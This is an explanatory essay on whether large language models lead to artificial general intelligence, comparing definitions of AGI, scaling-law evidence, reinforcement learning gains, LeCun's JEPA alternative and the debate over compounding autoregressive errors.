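# Whether large language models lead to artificial general intelligence, and whether their value depends on it

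## What counts as a language model, as AGI and as a route

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Developers usually then train it further on people's feedback and on tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. Building it has become a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations, according to the Google DeepMind study *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). Researchers disagree about whether LLMs lead to AGI and how much the models' value depends on the answer.

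*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the American research organisation RAND, reviewed forecasts of AGI and traced much of the apparent disagreement to differing definitions. But people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. Clarifying the definitions therefore won't end the dispute, though it will show which disagreements are about the machines themselves.

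### From predicting text to doing tasks

Training starts with an enormous body of text, which software cuts into tokens (words or fragments of words). The network takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program looks up the token that did come next and computes a penalty, the loss:

L = −ln p

where p is the probability that the network gave to the right token. If p was 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; if p was 0.01, it is about 4.6. The program then shifts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its nodes, a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Nobody writes in any grammar or geography. The network picks up whatever regularities make the next token easier to predict, and how far those amount to understanding is one of the things in dispute.

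This stage is called pretraining. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and a leading system built from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers can then train the resulting base model further on chosen examples of good answers or with reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and reward. The reward can be based on which answers people prefer or, in mathematics and code, on an automatic check of the result.

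Automatic checking rewards the model for a correct answer, whatever text led up to it, so training no longer rewards only resemblance to human writing. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year the later training stages, which include this kind of reward, have started to match and overtake pretraining in their use of computing power. "It just predicts the next word" is still a fair description of how an LLM produces its output, one token at a time, but it is out of date as a description of what developers train it to do.

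RL also helps models learn to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model without written reasoning answered "sugar cube" and defended the answer line by line. A reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues, and chose the coffee bean. Writing out these steps takes more computing power for every answer.

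An agent is an LLM inside a loop. Ordinary software, known as scaffolding, gives the model a goal and a set of tools, such as a browser, a code editor or a file for notes. The model writes a command, and the software runs it and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the task is finished. The network's weights normally stay frozen throughout, so anything the agent finds out is stored only in that text or in its notes.

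### A text predictor or a whole system

GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. People in this debate use "LLM" for either one, so they end up arguing about different things.

Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, is the clearest example of the disagreement over what counts as a language model. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, credits its success to classical AI techniques working alongside a neural network rather than to scaling, and his title implies that the product is not itself an LLM. In a post on X, Marcus (2026) counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code around the model ("symbolic" meaning software that follows explicit rules) and denied that this was a victory for "pure LLMs". But the case for current designs, as Sarma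 and colleagues summarise it, already includes tool use, document retrieval and chains of thought. The two sides therefore disagree about whether Claude Code counts in favour of LLMs, although they do not disagree about how it works.

Marcus is right that a bare text predictor did not do this. But counting lines of code does not show how much each part contributed. Programmers had file editors and search commands for decades without getting an agent out of them, until a model could use them. A better test would be to run the same scaffolding with a weaker model, then the original model without the scaffolding.

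Yann LeCun, a Turing Award laureate and perhaps the best-known critic of the LLM route, objects instead to autoregressive models, which produce one token after another. He argues that they lack sensory grounding, the capacity to plan, and a world model, meaning an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including as a result of one's own actions. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, prefers to talk about "large foundation models". In the interview that Kantrowitz (2026) published as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, Hassabis treats the company's video generator as a step towards a world model. An argument against text predictors might not apply to that kind of system.

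The least confusing definition of an LLM is the trained network. This includes all its training, reinforcement learning among it, and any ability to handle images and sound. The tools and notes it uses are part of the agent.

### Three definitions of AGI

Sarma and colleagues use "AGI" for systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is close to the wording in the founding charter of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Hassabis uses it for a system with all human cognitive capabilities, "and I mean all". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures this as a percentage.

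| | Most valuable work | All human capabilities | Score across domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Sarma and colleagues | Hassabis, in Kantrowitz | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Human standard | People who do the work | The best in every field | One well-educated adult |
| Physical skill | Left open | Required | Excluded |
| Lasting learning in use | Only where the work needs it | Required | One tenth of the score |
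| Pass mark | "Most" | Everything | 100% |

Under a definition based on work, only results count, so it is not a defect if an agent keeps notes in a file because its weights cannot change, as long as the job gets done. This kind of definition is hard to apply because nobody has defined "most" precisely, and because it is hard to decide where a piece of work begins and ends. The RAND study is an unintended example. LLMs drafted most of its prose, while the human researchers gave direction, checked facts and removed faulty citations, some of them to papers that did not exist. One could argue either way about whether the models did the work of writing a policy report.

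There is also a delay between building a system that can do the work and using it across the economy. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Forecasts also depend heavily on wording. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than the median date for high-level machine intelligence.

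Hassabis's standard for AGI is the best that any human brain has done. The system must come up with a breakthrough conjecture, rather than just solve one, or a theory like general relativity, or a new genre of art. It must also control a body as well as an athlete does. In January 2026 he put this five to ten years away and said the systems of the day were "nowhere near" such invention, however many of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems they solved. AI has since gone much further in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list a finite-time blowup proof for the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum speed-ups. But people had posed both problems, so even these results do not show the kind of invention Hassabis requires.

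Hassabis told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that his definition "has never changed", according to the news report *DeepMind CEO*. When Kantrowitz suggested to him that a machine with all these abilities would count as superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work), he replied that individual humans have managed such feats. That is true, though no one person has managed all of them. Others at his own laboratory set a different threshold. Genewein and colleagues place AGI at roughly the median human on most cognitive tasks. Another Google DeepMind group, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), has proposed ten cognitive faculties and a protocol for evaluating systems on them, which would make it possible to test for at least some of the abilities Hassabis requires.

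Hendrycks and colleagues also use ten domains, which they take from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from over a century of test results. Each domain is worth 10 points, and the tests are adapted from those psychologists give to people. GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for long-term memory storage. A model can use long inputs and document search to make up for missing memory, but it gets no credit for doing so. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". Marcus and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who debated each other about AI in 2019, both put their names to this definition, so people can apparently agree on what AGI is while disagreeing about how to reach it.

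*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the averaging because strength in one domain can hide a complete absence in another. A system with full marks in nine domains and none in memory storage would average 90%, but the tenth root of the product of its ten scores would be zero. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that such a system would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile beside the total. A companion article in AI Frontiers names visual processing and continual learning (acquiring lasting knowledge and skill while in use) as the largest remaining challenges, and judges both tractable.

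*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) provides notation that helps compare the definitions. Let f(t) be how well a system performs on task t, and let Q be the weights given to the tasks. Generality is then the average of f(t) under Q. A definition based on work puts the weight on tasks whose results people pay for. The Hendrycks score gives each domain a tenth of the weight. Hassabis's definition uses the lowest f(t) instead of an average. Dhar and colleagues also caution that two systems with the same average, however it is weighted, can fail on very different tasks, one on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest.

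If an LLM agent did most office work well, but relied on notes for memory and had never originated a theory, LLMs would have led to AGI on the RAND definition, provided that office work makes up most valuable work. The same agent would lose up to ten points on the Hendrycks score for memory alone, and it would fall far short of Hassabis's definition.

The definition of AGI also affects whether language models' value depends on reaching it. If AGI means doing most valuable work, then "valuable without AGI" can only mean doing a smaller share of that work. On Hassabis's definition, machines could do nearly all paid work and still might not be AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately separate AGI from economic value. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone earned billions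 without being generally intelligent.

### Four readings of "route"

"Lead to" can mean that scaling alone produces AGI, by adding parameters, data and computing power with very little change to the design. Sarma and colleagues use the term "scaling maximalists" for people who expect this, and give Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as an example. Much of the support comes from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to measurements of how prediction error falls as models grow. Few people seem to hold the view in its pure form. Even Amodei describes a loop in which models that are good at coding and research produce the next generation of models, which involves more than scaling alone.

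On a looser reading, LLMs are a core part of AGI but need additions. Hassabis is certain that foundation models will be a key component of AGI, and the only question he sees is whether they will be the sole component. If pushed, he expects AGI to need one or two more breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning. Genewein and colleagues report a relatively broad consensus that current methods are not enough for AGI, even with tools and written reasoning. They class continual learning as an evolution of the current paradigm and reserve "paradigm shift" for completely new architectures or training procedures. The distinction is blurry, because a transformer (the network design behind most current models) that rewrote its own weights every night could count as either.

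LLMs could also speed up research that finds another design for AGI, and the finished system might contain no language model. In that case, LLMs would have led to AGI even if LeCun is right about the architecture. However, Sarma and colleagues report the argument that current systems may be unable to invent the architectures that would succeed, because doing so requires conceptual leaps they cannot reliably make.

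Another possibility is that LLMs contribute nothing essential to AGI. According to Hassabis, LeCun thinks they are "some kind of dead end". LeCun's proposed alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, learns abstract representations of the world from observation instead of predicting tokens. It is still a form of deep learning, so this view rejects language models but not neural networks in general.

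There are four positions on these questions, and they do not match the readings one for one. Amodei and others hold that scaling up LLMs and improving them step by step will lead to AGI, perhaps within a few years. LeCun and Marcus hold that AGI needs a different approach, built around world models or explicit symbolic reasoning. Others, whose view is close to that of Hassabis, hold that some pieces are probably missing and that no one yet knows for certain which. A fourth group holds that building LLMs into products is worthwhile whether or not it ever leads to AGI.

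## The case that language models lead to AGI

Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, regards the question of how far text models can go as settled. "It is going to go to AGI", he told Kantrowitz in April 2026 in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, after OpenAI had shut down its video generator to concentrate on the GPT series. He said the company was "70-80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years. It would still be "jagged", by which he meant superhuman at many tasks and poor at some very basic ones, but it would manage almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. This is close to the definition of AGI as the ability to do most valuable work, but well short of what Hassabis means by the term.

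Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a June 2025 essay that OpenAI had built systems "smarter than people in many ways" (quoted in RCR Wireless, *AI — ‘superintelligence’ or the ‘illusion of thinking’?*, 2025). He has also said that we are already starting to slip past AGI towards superintelligence (Kahn, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, 2026). Dario Amodei told the Davos meeting in January 2026 that models would reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years.

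Proponents argue that a model's prediction error falls predictably as developers add parameters, data and computing power. Models with lower error have proved better at a very wide range of tasks, including many they weren't specifically trained for. Reinforcement learning then teaches them to reason and to work on long tasks. Critics have said several times that progress had reached a limit, and developers have overcome or avoided each one. Proponents therefore see no reason to assume that AGI needs an undiscovered principle.

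### How error falls with scale

Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief scientist, and colleagues published influential scaling laws in 2020. Most people now use the form that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2022, after training over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the average loss per token at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because the next word of a text is partly a matter of chance. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model being too small, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training it on too little text. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly the terms shrink as N and D grow.

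Hoffmann and colleagues gave the exponents as about 0.34 and 0.28. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found the unrounded values, 0.3392 and 0.2849, in comments in the source file of Hoffmann's paper. With these values, multiplying the parameters by ten divides A/N^a by 10^0.3392, or about 2.18, a cut of 54%. Multiplying the data by ten divides B/D^b by 10^0.2849, or about 1.93, a cut of 48%.

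These percentages apply only to the reducible part of the loss, which in a good model is already small. Hoffmann's team tested their findings by building a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training data. *Chinchilla Scaling* also contains a refit of the formula, so one can work out Chinchilla's loss, and that of a model with ten times more of both, on either set of constants:

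| | E | A/N^a | B/D^b | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 2022 constants | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.921 |
| Ten times larger, 2022 constants | 1.693 | 0.039 | 0.074 | 1.806 |
| Chinchilla, refitted constants | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Ten times larger, refitted constants | 1.817 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

With the 2022 constants, halving the reducible loss takes about a hundred times the computing power, since the computation needed for training grows roughly with the number of parameters (N) times the number of training tokens (D). The total loss falls by only 6%, and the typical probability that the model gives to the right token rises from about 15% to about 16%.

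The refit was necessary because the original fitting software had stopped too early, as the Chinchilla team later confirmed. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the training runs from a published chart, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot, and got exponents of 0.3478 for model size and 0.3658 for data. With these exponents, a tenfold increase in model size cuts its term in the loss by 55%, and a tenfold increase in data cuts its term by 57%. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports nearly the same exponents from the same data. The original exponent for model size has therefore held up well, but the one for data was too low. The refit also raised the floor, the loss that no model of any size could get below, to 1.817. On the original constants, a tenfold enlargement of Chinchilla would reach 1.806.

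Extrapolating much further is riskier. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for other constants that fitted at least as well as those from the standard procedure. It then extended the resulting curves to 300 times the computing power of the largest run. The curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set, in how much computing power a given loss would require. The law is good evidence that a larger model with more data will predict better, but much weaker evidence about how much computing power a particular improvement will take.

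Gary Marcus, quoted in R&D World, objects that scaling laws are "empirical observations, like Moore's Law", which ran out. He is right that they are empirical. But under the formula, gains shrink but never stop, so a halt would have to come from a shortage of data or computing power, or from the formula failing at larger sizes.

### From lower error to broad abilities

Brockman argues that predicting text should produce general ability because a good predictor has to learn the process that generated the data, and can then apply that process in new contexts. For instance, a model that can do a sum will predict the last line of its worked solution much more easily than a model that can't.

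Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the best evidence for this link in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. For years, OpenAI has measured its models' log-perplexity, or average loss, on text kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could make productive use of a chain of thought. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what Pachocki calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. These figures are not comparable with Chinchilla's, which come from different text split into tokens differently. Altman and Brockman call perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

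A model's loss measures only how well it predicts text, yet it tracks a remarkable number of abilities. But OpenAI matched the abilities to the losses afterwards, and Pachocki himself writes that it was not at all clear in advance that they would appear where they did. He expects more to appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.7, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, but does not know what they will be. The curve therefore doesn't show whether the next model will be able to run a company or learn a trade.

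### Reinforcement learning and the walls

METR, a research group, measures the length of software tasks by how long they take a human programmer, and counts a model as able to handle tasks of a given length if it succeeds about half the time. The model behind the original ChatGPT could handle tasks of about 30 seconds, and GPT-4, in 2023, about 4 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 40 minutes for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 3 hours for GPT-5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. According to an Anthropic text on the site 53AI, Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

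The pace also picked up around the time reinforcement learning became important. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the research group's combined index of benchmarks has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The timing fits the argument but does not prove that reinforcement learning caused the speedup. METR's tasks are also well defined, self-contained and easy to check, which, as Lee points out, much human work is not. Brockman concedes that developers have become very good at training models on tasks they can measure, but that a poem is much harder to grade. He expects models to help by grading open-ended work against written criteria, and the argument depends on this or a similar method working.

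The best-known claim of a stall concerned pretraining. According to the subtitle of Lee (2025), *OpenAI just released GPT-5—it just didn’t call it that*, GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI released in early 2025, demonstrated the "power and limits of pretrained models". OpenAI's loss figures suggest that the people who saw a stall were largely right. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reads them as showing that pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that nearly all of the progress in between came from later stages of training. From GPT-5.3 onwards, in 2026, the loss fell steeply again. OpenAI credits most of this drop to long-term research and investment in computing power. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the loss curve is partly an artefact of measurement, which is possible, since OpenAI admits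 that it has little held-out data of this kind.

Researchers at Apple reported a different limit in June 2025. When they gave reasoning models increasingly complex puzzles, performance collapsed beyond a certain point, and the models wrote shorter reasoning just as the puzzles got harder. By late 2026, OpenAI's models were answering long-standing open questions in mathematics one after another. Those results make it hard to keep treating the collapse as a limit on how difficult a problem such models can solve, though they don't show that the models would now pass Apple's puzzles.

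Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, agrees with the title of his Sequoia Capital interview, *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, although he also thought that pretraining had reached diminishing returns. One can therefore believe that language models lead to AGI without believing that scaling alone will get them there. The history supports him only in part. OpenAI got around the stall in pretraining by changing its method. Reinforcement learning was an old idea, but using it on this scale to teach language models to reason was new, and the scaling laws did not predict it. This is better evidence that developers can find the breakthroughs they need than that they already have them.

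### The gap between error and ability

The scaling law predicts how well a model predicts text. It does not contain a term for what the model can do. Kaplan showed how far the two can come apart in a reply to Pachocki on 4 December 2026, which IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports. He compared the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

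| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Kaplan found the same pattern in three Anthropic models, whose scores rose from 130 to 140 with hardly any change in loss.

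These figures help the case for LLMs by showing that reinforcement learning can add a great deal of ability to a network without making it better at predicting text. But they also mean that the scaling laws, the most reliable regularity in the field, do not cover the stage of training that produced much of the recent progress. For that stage, the evidence is a trend in benchmark scores. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) accepts the scaling laws but points out that better benchmark results are not evidence that a system meets the structural requirements of general intelligence if the benchmarks do not test for all of them.

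Pachocki concedes much of this. In the list of weaknesses that Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reproduces, he notes that perplexity does not directly correspond to any task people care about, and that reasoning adds ability without lowering perplexity. He also says that nobody knows the floor, the E in the formula, for OpenAI's data. He expects progress on the measure to slow as models approach the floor, while each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence. That may be true, but it is a conjecture about how loss relates to ability, and the scaling law provides no evidence for it.

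### Forecasts with dates

At Davos, Amodei forecast, in Kahn's paraphrase, that models would replace the work of all software developers within a year and that half of white-collar jobs would disappear within five. The first deadline, January 2027, is less than two months away and companies still employ software developers, so the first forecast, read literally, looks set to fail. When Brockman praised the models in April, he described a more limited change. One of his engineers could now hand over a design document and get back a working, tested system, but the engineer still wrote the document. A forecast that models would write most of the code while people decided what to build would have been much more accurate.

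Brockman's forecast extends to about spring 2028. It will be harder to judge, because he has not said what the "70-80%" is a percentage of, and he describes the threshold for AGI as more of a "vibe" than science. Hendrycks and colleagues at least base their percentages on a list of tests.

Sarma and colleagues note that too few forecasts in the field have been resolved to check how reliable its forecasters are. They also found that estimates of when AGI will arrive had moved earlier across expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. People without a product to sell have therefore shortened their timelines too, though lab leaders' timelines are still among the shortest. Amodei could be wrong about 2027 and still be right that language models lead to AGI. A missed deadline would count against his timing, but only repeated misses would count against the case itself.

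### The claim that AGI is already here

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), four scholars at the University of California San Diego, argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an essay in *Nature*, that current LLMs are already AGI by any reasonable standard. They start from the idea of a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and require breadth across domains and real competence in each. They don't require perfection or mastery of everything, since no person has either. Nor do they require a humanlike mind, since that is only one kind of mind.

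Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels, as Johnson explains in an article for the university. The lowest level requires a machine to hold an adequate conversation. In a Turing test at the same university, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The expert level includes achieving gold-medal results at olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The superhuman level consists of revolutionary discoveries, which Chen and colleagues do not require of machines because hardly any humans make them. They conclude that LLMs have passed the first two levels, and that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

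Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that this confuses good performance on tests with flexibility in the real world. The same behaviour can come from very different processes. In one study they cite, LLMs often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable, but gave confident verdicts in cases where people held back because the evidence was thin. This is a good example because it shows a situation in which LLMs and people behave differently. Other parts of their reply are now dated. They rely on studies from 2023 to claim that AI can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job. They also play down AI’s mathematics as recombining known techniques on sometimes obscure problems, a view that was easier to defend before the proofs of late 2026.

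Philosophers raised other objections in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Tim Maudlin pointed out that a big enough look-up table could give all the right answers without being intelligent, so behaviour alone cannot define intelligence. This is a sound objection to a definition of intelligence, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know what work a machine can do. Daniel Story noticed that the essay defines AGI by what humans can do but dismisses the demand for a body as bias in favour of humans, even though controlling a body is one of the things humans can do.

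One could leave physical skill out of the definition, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, but the models' lack of long-term memory would still be a problem. Chen and colleagues could answer that a person with severe amnesia is still generally intelligent, and most people would probably agree, but such a person would find it very hard to keep most jobs without help. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has also said that AGI has arrived. His example, an agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, has a similar gap, since he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

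## The case that AGI needs a different approach

In April 2026 Yann LeCun told an audience at Brown University that the AI industry had invested hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that LLMs would reach human-level intelligence. "It's complete BS", he said, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports his view that LLMs are useful but will not lead to real intelligence.

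Other critics reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Richard Sutton and David Silver object to learning by imitation, Gary Marcus to the lack of explicit symbols, and François Chollet to the way the field thinks about intelligence. Their arguments can hold even if scaling still works. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* surveys the alternatives and concedes that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

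### LeCun: language is the easy part

LeCun sees text as a version of the world that people have already simplified. Text uses a fixed list of symbols, so a network with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can give each one a probability of coming next. The possible next frames of a video are too numerous to list. Even a small colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, can take 256^196,608 forms, a number with over 470,000 digits. LeCun therefore regards success with language as poor evidence that a system could cope with the physical world.

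LeCun thinks LLMs lack a world model. A machine that had one could plan by simulating actions and choosing the ones that lead to its goal. At Brown, he said that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, which might make them dangerous. This claim seems too broad for software, where a coding agent can often correctly describe what a command will do before running it. It is more plausible for physical tasks, such as handling a stack of wet dishes.

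In *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, LeCun also compares the training text of an LLM, which he puts at 10^13 tokens, with what a four-year-old has seen, which he puts at 10^15 bytes. The second figure assumes that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second for 16 hours a day, but *Highlights* also cites an estimate of about 2 megabytes a second. At four bytes per token, the child has taken in about forty times as much data as the LLM at the higher rate, and only four times as much at the lower one. Much of what the eye sends is also repetitive, and children who are blind from birth grow up intelligent without it. There is a great deal of data outside text, but the comparison does not show that intelligence depends on it.

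### How JEPA predicts

LeCun's alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), doesn't predict frames, so it doesn't have to list every possible one. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, including LeCun, built a small version with 15 million parameters (*LeWorldModel*, 2026). It learns from recordings of camera frames and the actions taken between them.

A network called the encoder turns each frame into a list of 192 numbers, z. A second network, the predictor, takes the current list and an action and guesses the list for the next frame, ẑ. The training program then compares the guess with what the encoder produces from the real next frame:

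prediction loss = ‖ẑ − z‖²

This is the squared distance between the two lists. The comparison is between representations, not pictures, so the encoder can discard details that no one could predict. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which describes a much larger model trained on over a million hours of video, gives the example of keeping an object's path while ignoring the exact position of each leaf on a tree.

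If the encoder gives every frame the same 192 numbers, the predictor is always right and the loss is zero, but the representation is useless. Researchers call this collapse. Maes and colleagues prevent it by adding a second term to the loss, which pushes the lists of numbers from many different frames to spread out in a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) in every direction.

To plan, the software encodes the current view and a picture of the goal. It runs many random sequences of actions through the predictor, keeps those predicted to end closest to the goal, and generates similar sequences to try next. After several rounds, it carries out the first few actions of the best sequence, encodes the new view, and plans again. The whole search takes under a second.

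*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that the encoder keeps the right information under certain conditions. The proof assumes that the world consists of independent hidden variables, such as position and speed, that each follow a bell curve and have a correlation of ρ from one moment to the next. A representation that copies these variables also has a correlation of ρ, while one that distorts them by a polynomial of degree d has a correlation of only ρ^d. If ρ is 0.9, for example, a squared distortion lowers it to 0.81. Training favours representations that agree from one moment to the next, and the best of these recovers the true variables, up to a rotation.

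Klindt and colleagues also proved that, within the class of worlds they studied, only the bell curve gives this guarantee. That condition is demanding, since a door is usually open or shut, and the position of a cup depends on the hand holding it. LeWorldModel did worse than its rivals in its simplest test environment. Maes and colleagues suspect the bell-curve term was the reason, because that environment has few real variables to spread out.

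Maes and colleagues also say that their planning works only over short horizons. LeCun proposes to solve this with a hierarchy of JEPAs, which *VJEPA* (2026) describes as making predictions at several levels and timescales, so that a rough plan for the day could guide a detailed plan for the next movement. So far, JEPA robots have mostly moved objects around a table, with people supplying pictures of the intermediate steps, while LLM agents can already complete some software tasks that take a person 12 hours. The comparison is hardly fair, because JEPA has had far less money and works on a different kind of problem, but its advantage in long-range planning is still a hypothesis. LeCun told the Brown audience that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence.

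JEPA may also become a component of systems that include language models, rather than replace them. Assran and colleagues got V-JEPA 2 to answer questions about videos by attaching it to a language model.

### Whether errors compound

LeCun has an older argument against any model that writes one token after another. A Japanese page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, reproduces his statement of it. Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer off every path that leads to a correct one. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

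P = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. Halving the error rate raises that chance only to about 0.7%. LeCun concluded that training can reduce the problem but not eliminate it. PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* reports that he still described autoregressive LLMs as "doomed" in September 2025.

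The algebra is correct, but it assumes a constant error rate, independent errors, and no repairs, as Miranda points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026). LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025). The assumption about repairs matters even more. If a system makes an error on 1% of steps but catches and fixes 99% of those errors, only 0.01% of steps leave a lasting error, and the chance of success over 1,000 steps is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%.

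That reply moves the limit without removing it, since the same system would be back at about 0.005% after 100,000 steps. Miranda suggests another model, in which a system that has gone wrong has some chance of recovering at every later step. If it goes wrong with probability e at each step and recovers with probability r, in the long run it is on track r/(e + r) of the time. With e at 1% and r at 10%, that is 91%, however long the task. This model fits work where only the final result counts, such as a program that has to pass its tests, but not work where a single mistake is permanent, such as paying the wrong person. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) contains a formal version of LeCun's argument, but it too assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error, whereas a reasoning model can write that its last step was wrong and start again.

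Experiments show that models' errors depend on one another and are more likely at some steps than others. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that the rest are so easy that they add little to the risk of error. This would make the effective n much smaller, although they admit that no one has measured all the quantities in their model on a single benchmark. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found an effect in the other direction. Models that were given the plan and the knowledge for a long task, and only had to carry it out, made more mistakes once their context contained their earlier ones. Larger models had the same problem, but written reasoning reduced it.

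*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* also solves LeCun's formula for the number of steps at which success falls to 50%, which is roughly 0.69/e, where e is the error rate per step. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% therefore raises that number from about 69 to about 690. On a test of single steps, the same improvement would raise the score only from 99% to 99.9%.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) took this much further with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks must be moved between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The system gave each agent a tiny part of the task, had several agents vote on every step, and completed over a million steps without an error. If nine agents each err 1% of the time, independently, a majority will be wrong only about once in 80 million steps. But voting doesn't help when all the agents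 tend to make the same mistake, and someone has to know how to divide up the task, which is easy for the Tower of Hanoi but very hard for running a company.

The quality of the feedback matters too. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites evidence that asking a model to reconsider can lead it to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. So a repair rate of 99% is most believable where something outside the model, such as a test suite, detects the errors.

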